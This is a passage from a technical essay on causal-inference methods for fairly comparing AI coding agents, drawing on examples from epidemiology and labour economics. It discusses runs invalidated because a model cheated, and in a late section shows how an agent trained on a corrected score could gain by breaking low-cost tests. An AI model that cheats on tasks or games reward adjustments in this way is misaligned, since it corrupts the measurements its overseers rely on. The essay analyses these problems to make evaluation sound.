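2. Add the cost back to each score, $\tilde{Y} = Y + \hat{b}D$, and regress the result on the agent alone.

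The last row of the table shows the result when the evaluator hasn't measured disorder. The first regression's estimate for failing tests then includes the effect of the disorder that comes with them, so failing tests appear to lower the score by 1 point.

| | Reference agent | New agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 60 | 59 | −1 |
| Average number of failing tests | 10 | 12 | +2 |
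| Quality with 0.5 points added back per test | 65 | 65 | 0 |
| Quality with 1 point added back per test | 70 | 71 | +1 |

The two-step method correctly estimates the direct effect as 0 when disorder is measured. If disorder is not measured, the estimate is +1, the same wrong answer that an ordinary regression gives, because the method does not protect against a hidden common cause.

A single regression that included disorder would also have given 0 here. The second step matters when the agent affects disorder too. Suppose the new agent breaks one test directly and also adds a unit of disorder, which breaks another test and lowers quality by a further point. Its repositories then average 12 failing tests and a quality of 58. With the number of failing tests held equal, the agent still lowers quality by 1 point by tangling the code. A single regression also holds disorder equal, so it leaves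 out this harm and gives 0. Sequential g-estimation uses disorder only in the first step, to estimate correctly how much each failing test lowers quality. The second step adds back 6 points for the 12 failing tests, which gives 64. The reference agent gets 65, so the estimate is −1, which is correct.

This simple version assumes that a failing test does the same harm however tangled the code is. *A Regression-with-Residuals Method for Estimating Controlled Direct Effects* (Zhou and Wodtke, 2018) proposes an alternative that can drop this assumption. It takes each repository's disorder, subtracts the average disorder for the agent that worked there, and uses the remainder in a single regression. The regression can no longer attribute the harm an agent did by adding disorder to the disorder itself, so it also gives −1, and the evaluator can let the harm from a failing test vary with the remaining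 disorder.

Agents may also differ in how many points they lose per failing test. Suppose the new agent scores 1 point lower than the reference agent when there are no failing tests, but loses 0.3 points per failing test while the reference agent loses 0.5. The new agent's direct effect is then −1 with no failing tests, 0 with five and +1 with ten. When agents differ in this way, the evaluator has to estimate the loss per failing test separately for each agent and state the number of failing tests to which the result applies.

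The estimated effect of each failing test on the score is uncertain. Since the agents differ by two failing tests, an error of 0.1 points in this estimate changes the answer by 0.2 points. The usual standard errors from the second regression don't include this uncertainty. Acharya and colleagues derive a correction, and *DirectEffects* (Blackwell, 2024) is free software for the method.

In one application, Acharya and colleagues discuss whether fewer women are in politics today in countries where people's ancestors farmed with ploughs. Ploughs favoured male labour, but they may also have made countries richer, and income may help women into politics, so income is an affected feature. In data on 153 countries, the estimated total effect of universal plough use on women's share of political positions is −2.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.1. With income held at its average, the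 estimated direct effect is −4.8 points (95% interval −9.4 to −0.2). The first step controls for seven things that ploughs might have affected and that might influence both income and women's representation, including wars, oil and a communist past. These seven, together with a few geographic and historical variables, are very unlikely to cover everything relevant over several centuries.

An evaluator of coding agents can get a better estimate by breaking tests on purpose. The evaluator copies some repositories, introduces faults that make randomly chosen tests fail in half of the copies, and has reference agents work in all of them. The difference in quality between the two halves shows how much a failing test lowers quality, without the evaluator having to measure disorder. If this experiment gives an effect of 0.5 per failing test and agents are assigned randomly, the second step gives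 the right answer by itself. The faults should resemble the ones that agents cause, since a missing semicolon and a corrupted database may each make one test fail but lower quality by different amounts.

### Marginal structural models

Sometimes the company changes agents during the work and chooses the next agent based on what the previous one left behind, such as the number of failing tests. That number is then a confounder for the next ticket, so the evaluator has to adjust for it. But the previous agent's work also affects the number, so controlling for it removes part of that agent's effect. *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Robins, Hernan and Brumback, 2000) solves this by using the feature to weight the cases instead of putting it in the regression.

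In a hypothetical example, a company has 400 repositories with two tickets each and picks the agent for each first ticket by coin flip. The new agent leaves the test suite broken in 100 of its 200 repositories, and the reference agent in 40 of its 200. Managers then give the second ticket to the new agent in 80% of the repositories with a clean suite and 20% of those with a broken one, and to the reference agent in the rest. Either agent scores 80 on the second ticket if the suite is clean and 60 if it is broken.

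If the new agent did both tickets everywhere, half of the suites would be broken and the second score would average 70. If the reference agent did both, a fifth would be broken and the average would be 76. The true effect of using the new agent for both tickets is therefore −6.

The records suggest the opposite. Among repositories where the new agent did both tickets, 80 had a clean suite and 20 a broken one, and the average score was 76. Where the reference agent did both, 32 were clean and 32 broken, and the average was 70. The new agent's average is 6 points higher because managers took it off repositories whose suites it had broken. Comparing only repositories in the same condition gives a difference of 0, because it leaves out the damage to the suites.

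The weight for each repository is one divided by the probability that it would get the agents it actually got, given its condition at each step:

$$w = \frac{1}{P(A_0) \times P(A_1 \mid A_0, L)}$$

$A_0$ and $A_1$ are the agents for the two tickets, and L is the condition of the suite between them. A repository where the new agent left a clean suite and stayed on has a weight of 1/(0.5 × 0.8) = 2.5. If the new agent left a broken suite and stayed on, the weight is 1/(0.5 × 0.2) = 10, because such repositories must also represent those where managers removed the agent after it left a broken suite.

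| Agents | Suite after first ticket | Repositories | Weight | Weighted number | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, new | Clean | 80 | 2.5 | 200 | 80 |
| New, new | Broken | 20 | 10 | 200 | 60 |
| Reference, reference | Clean | 32 | 10 | 320 | 80 |
| Reference, reference | Broken | 32 | 2.5 | 80 | 60 |

The weighted averages are 70 and 76, so the estimate is −6. The weights for each sequence of agents now add up to 400, as if every repository had gone through that sequence. In practice, the evaluator must estimate the probabilities from the records, usually with a logistic regression.

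The method requires a record of everything relevant that the managers took into account. It doesn't require a measure of hidden disorder, even if disorder affects both the tests and the quality. But if the managers also noticed tangled code and moved the new agent away from it, the weights would be wrong.

Ten tickets allow 1,024 possible sequences of agents, too many to compare one by one, so the evaluator needs a model of how the score depends on the sequence. For example, the score might change by a fixed amount for each ticket the new agent handles. Such a model is called a marginal structural model, and the weights are one way to fit it.

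Doctors' treatment decisions raise the same problem. In a companion analysis of men with HIV, those taking the drug zidovudine died at 3.6 times the rate of those not taking it. Doctors tended to give the drug to sicker patients, judging this partly by their count of CD4 immune cells, which the drug also affected. Controlling for the men's condition at the start lowered the ratio to 2.3. Also weighting for later changes in their condition lowered it to 0.7 (95% interval 0.6 to 1.0), which suggests that the drug helped. This estimate comes without a trial result to confirm it, but the ratio of 2.3 would have meant that the drug more than doubled the death rate, which would have been surprising.

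The weights become unstable when some choices are rare. If managers had kept the new agent on in only two of the 100 repositories where it broke the suite, those two would each have had a weight of 100 and together made up half of the new agent's average. If both had scored 10 points lower by chance, that average would have fallen by 5 points. The problem grows with the number of steps because the probabilities multiply. A repository that got an agent with a probability of 0.2 at each of ten steps would have a weight of almost ten million.

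Robins and colleagues recommend stabilized weights, which replace the 1 in the numerator with the probability of the same agents, ignoring the suite's condition. For the new agent in the table, this changes the weights from 2.5 and 10 to 0.625 and 2.5. Stabilizing doesn't affect a comparison of two sequences, because every weight within a sequence shrinks by the same factor, but it can make the estimate much more precise when a model combines many sequences. Evaluators sometimes cap large weights instead. Capping the weights at 5 in the example would give both sequences an average of 73.3, which would hide the whole effect.

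If a company never lets the new agent continue in a broken repository, weighting can't make up for the missing cases, and Robins and colleagues advise against using it. They give the example of workers who are off sick and so can't be exposed to a factory's chemicals. A method related to sequential g-estimation can still estimate effects from such data.

### Dropped runs and principal stratification

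Robins and colleagues also use weights to account for people who drop out of a study, and an evaluator could do the same for runs that were invalid because the model cheated. If half of the runs on hard tasks are invalid and none on easy tasks, each remaining hard run counts twice. This works if, among tasks with the same recorded features, the invalid runs would have had similar results to the valid ones had the model not cheated. That assumption fails if the model cheats when it is stuck and the records don't show that it was stuck.

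*Principal Stratification in Causal Inference* (Frangakis and Rubin, 2002) proposes comparing systems only on tasks of the same underlying type. With two systems, there are four types: tasks that give a valid run with both systems, only with the reference system, only with the new one, or with neither. A task's type doesn't depend on which system gets it, so a comparison within a type is fair, but only the first type has valid results for both systems.

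The same problem arises in medicine when patients die. *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework* considers a trial that measures quality of life after a year, which is undefined for patients who have died by then. If a treatment keeps very ill patients alive, survivors in the treated group may have a lower quality of life than survivors in the untreated group, even though the treatment harmed nobody. A fair comparison would include only patients who would have survived with or without the treatment.

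Statisticians disagree about how useful this approach is. A panel discussion recorded in *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials* considered the example of a vaccine's effect on the amount of virus in people who would catch HIV with or without it. Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen objected that nobody knows who these people are, either in the trial or in the next population. Devan Mehrotra replied that a major vaccine trial had used this approach for its planned main analysis. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* adds that the group may be small or even empty, in which case it is unclear how its results should inform a decision.

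An AI evaluator can partly answer the objection by running both systems on the same tasks several times to see which tasks give valid runs with both. But this set of tasks still depends on which two systems are compared. If a third system cheats on different tasks, comparing it with the reference system requires a different set.

### Lee's bounds

Often each system has run only once, on its own set of tasks. The evaluator then can't tell which valid runs would also have been valid with the other system, but can calculate the best and worst cases. Lee (2008) developed the standard method for this in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*.

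Suppose an evaluator randomly assigns 100 tasks to each of two systems. The reference system has 90 valid runs, with 50 successes. The new system has 60 valid runs, with 36 successes. The success rates among valid runs are 55.6% and 60%, so the new system seems about 4 points better.

Lee assumes monotonicity, which here means that any task that gives a valid run with the new system would also give one with the reference system. All 60 of the new system's valid runs then come from tasks of the first type. The reference system's 90 valid runs include about 60 on such tasks and 30 on tasks where the new system's run would have been invalid. The share to remove from the reference system's valid runs is

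$$p = \frac{0.90 - 0.60}{0.90} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The evaluator doesn't know which 30 runs to remove, so the calculation removes 30 failures to get one bound and 30 successes to get the other:

| Reference runs removed | Reference successes left | Reference rate | New rate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 failures | 50 of 60 | 83% | 60% | −23 |
| 30 successes | 20 of 60 | 33% | 60% | +27 |

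The apparent 4-point lead is therefore compatible with anything from a 23-point deficit to a 27-point lead. These bounds don't include random error, which would widen the range.

Lee applied the bounds to Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people. The government had randomly chosen which applicants could enrol, but wages are observable only for people with jobs, and the programme affected who had one. Ninety weeks after assignment, wages were missing for about 54% of the sample, yet the bounds put the effect on wages between 4.2% and 4.3%. The bounds were close because almost the same share of each group was working, which left very little to trim. Their width depends less on how much data is missing than on how much the missing share differs between the groups.

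After four years, the difference in employment was larger, and the analysis could only narrow the effect to between −3.7% and 11.2%. That range is still far narrower than the −75% to +80% from an older method, which fills in the highest or lowest plausible wage for everyone without a job.

Lee's method has no such advantage in the AI example, where treating each invalid run as either a success or a failure gives an equally narrow range without assuming monotonicity. The new system then has 36 to 76 successes and the reference system has 50 to 60, so the difference is between −24 and +26 points. This range is for a slightly different comparison, of how the systems would do on all the tasks if every run were valid. Lee's bounds are more useful for outcomes such as completion time, where a missing value could be almost anything.

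Monotonicity is also a strong assumption about AI systems. In Job Corps, it fails if help with job searches gets some people into work while counselling sends others back to school. Similarly, the new system may cheat more often overall but not cheat on some tasks where the reference system does. Lee calls the assumption fundamentally untestable because each person is in only one group. An evaluator who runs both systems on the same tasks can check it roughly by counting how often only the new system's run is valid.

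Equal shares of valid runs can be misleading. If each system has 60 valid runs, there is nothing to trim, but the two sets may come from different kinds of task. As a partial check, Lee suggests comparing the recorded characteristics of the remaining cases. If one system's valid runs are mostly on short tasks and the other's are mostly on long ones, monotonicity is false.

### Training on a corrected estimate

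These methods correct an estimate after the work is finished. They don't make the estimate safe to use as a reward, because a system trained on it can still exploit errors in the model used to compute it.

Suppose an evaluator uses sequential g-estimation and correctly finds that each failing test lowers the score by 0.5 points on average, then adds an allowance of 0.5 points per failing test during training. The agent can still gain by breaking tests whose failures lower the score by less than that. If half the tests lower it by 0.1 points when they fail and the other half by 0.9, the agent can break two of the first kind, losing 0.2 points and receiving an allowance of 1, so its adjusted score rises by 0.8. The estimate was correct for the tests that failed before training, but training changes which tests fail.

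Training on an upper bound that counts the new system's invalid runs as successes would reward the system for cheating on tasks it can't solve, so a developer who must train on a bound should use the lower one. For failing tests, the hand-over count is a better basis for a reward than any of these corrections.

### Sensitivity analysis and reporting

A sensitivity analysis shows how the conclusion changes if an assumption is wrong by a given amount. In sequential g-estimation, a hidden common cause of the affected feature and the outcome would make their unexplained parts correlated. Acharya and colleagues recalculate the direct effect for different strengths of this correlation.

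In the coding example, it is easier to vary the cost of a failing test. An evaluator who hasn't measured disorder knows only that each extra failing test goes with a 1-point drop in quality, and that some of the drop may be due to other problems in the code. The direct effect is −1 plus twice the true cost:

| True cost of a failing test | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of the new agent | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | +1 |

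The new agent is better at equal difficulty only if failing tests themselves cause more than half of the drop. Engineers who know the code may have an informed opinion about that, and the experiment with deliberately broken tests could settle it.

For dropped runs, the evaluator can vary the number of tasks that break monotonicity, meaning tasks that would give a valid run only with the new system. In the example, this number is at most 10, because the reference system had only 10 invalid runs. If 5 tasks in every 100 break monotonicity, the bounds widen to −35 and +38 points. If 10 do, the bounds are −48 and +52.

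Such wide bounds don't help anyone choose a system. Montgomery and colleagues warn that without strong assumptions, it is often impossible to put finite bounds on this kind of bias. Success rates always have bounds because they must fall between 0% and 100%, but the bounds may reflect only that range.

An evaluator can more usefully ask what would have to be true for the new system to be better. Under monotonicity, let r be the reference system's success rate on the 30 tasks where only its runs are valid. It then has 50 − 30r successes on the other 60 tasks, where the new system has 36, so the new system is ahead if r is above 14/30, or about 47%. The reference system's overall rate is 56%, so the new system leads if the 30 tasks are of ordinary difficulty. But if the new system cheats mainly on hard tasks, and the reference system solves only 30% of them, the new system is 8 percentage points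 behind. An evaluator can get some idea of r from how other systems do on the tasks where the new system cheated.

A report on the coding agent should start with the total effect of −1, which needs the fewest assumptions. If it also gives a direct effect, it should state the number of failing tests at which it compares the agents, how much it assumed each failing test lowers the score, and the basis for that figure. For weighted estimates, it should include the largest weights and the factors that the evaluator believes determined which agent got which task.

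When each system has 100 runs and invalid runs are dropped, readers need only four counts: 90 valid runs and 50 successes for the reference system, and 60 valid runs and 36 successes for the new one. From these, they can calculate the new system's 4-point lead among valid runs, its 14-point deficit if invalid runs count as failures, and all of the bounds above.
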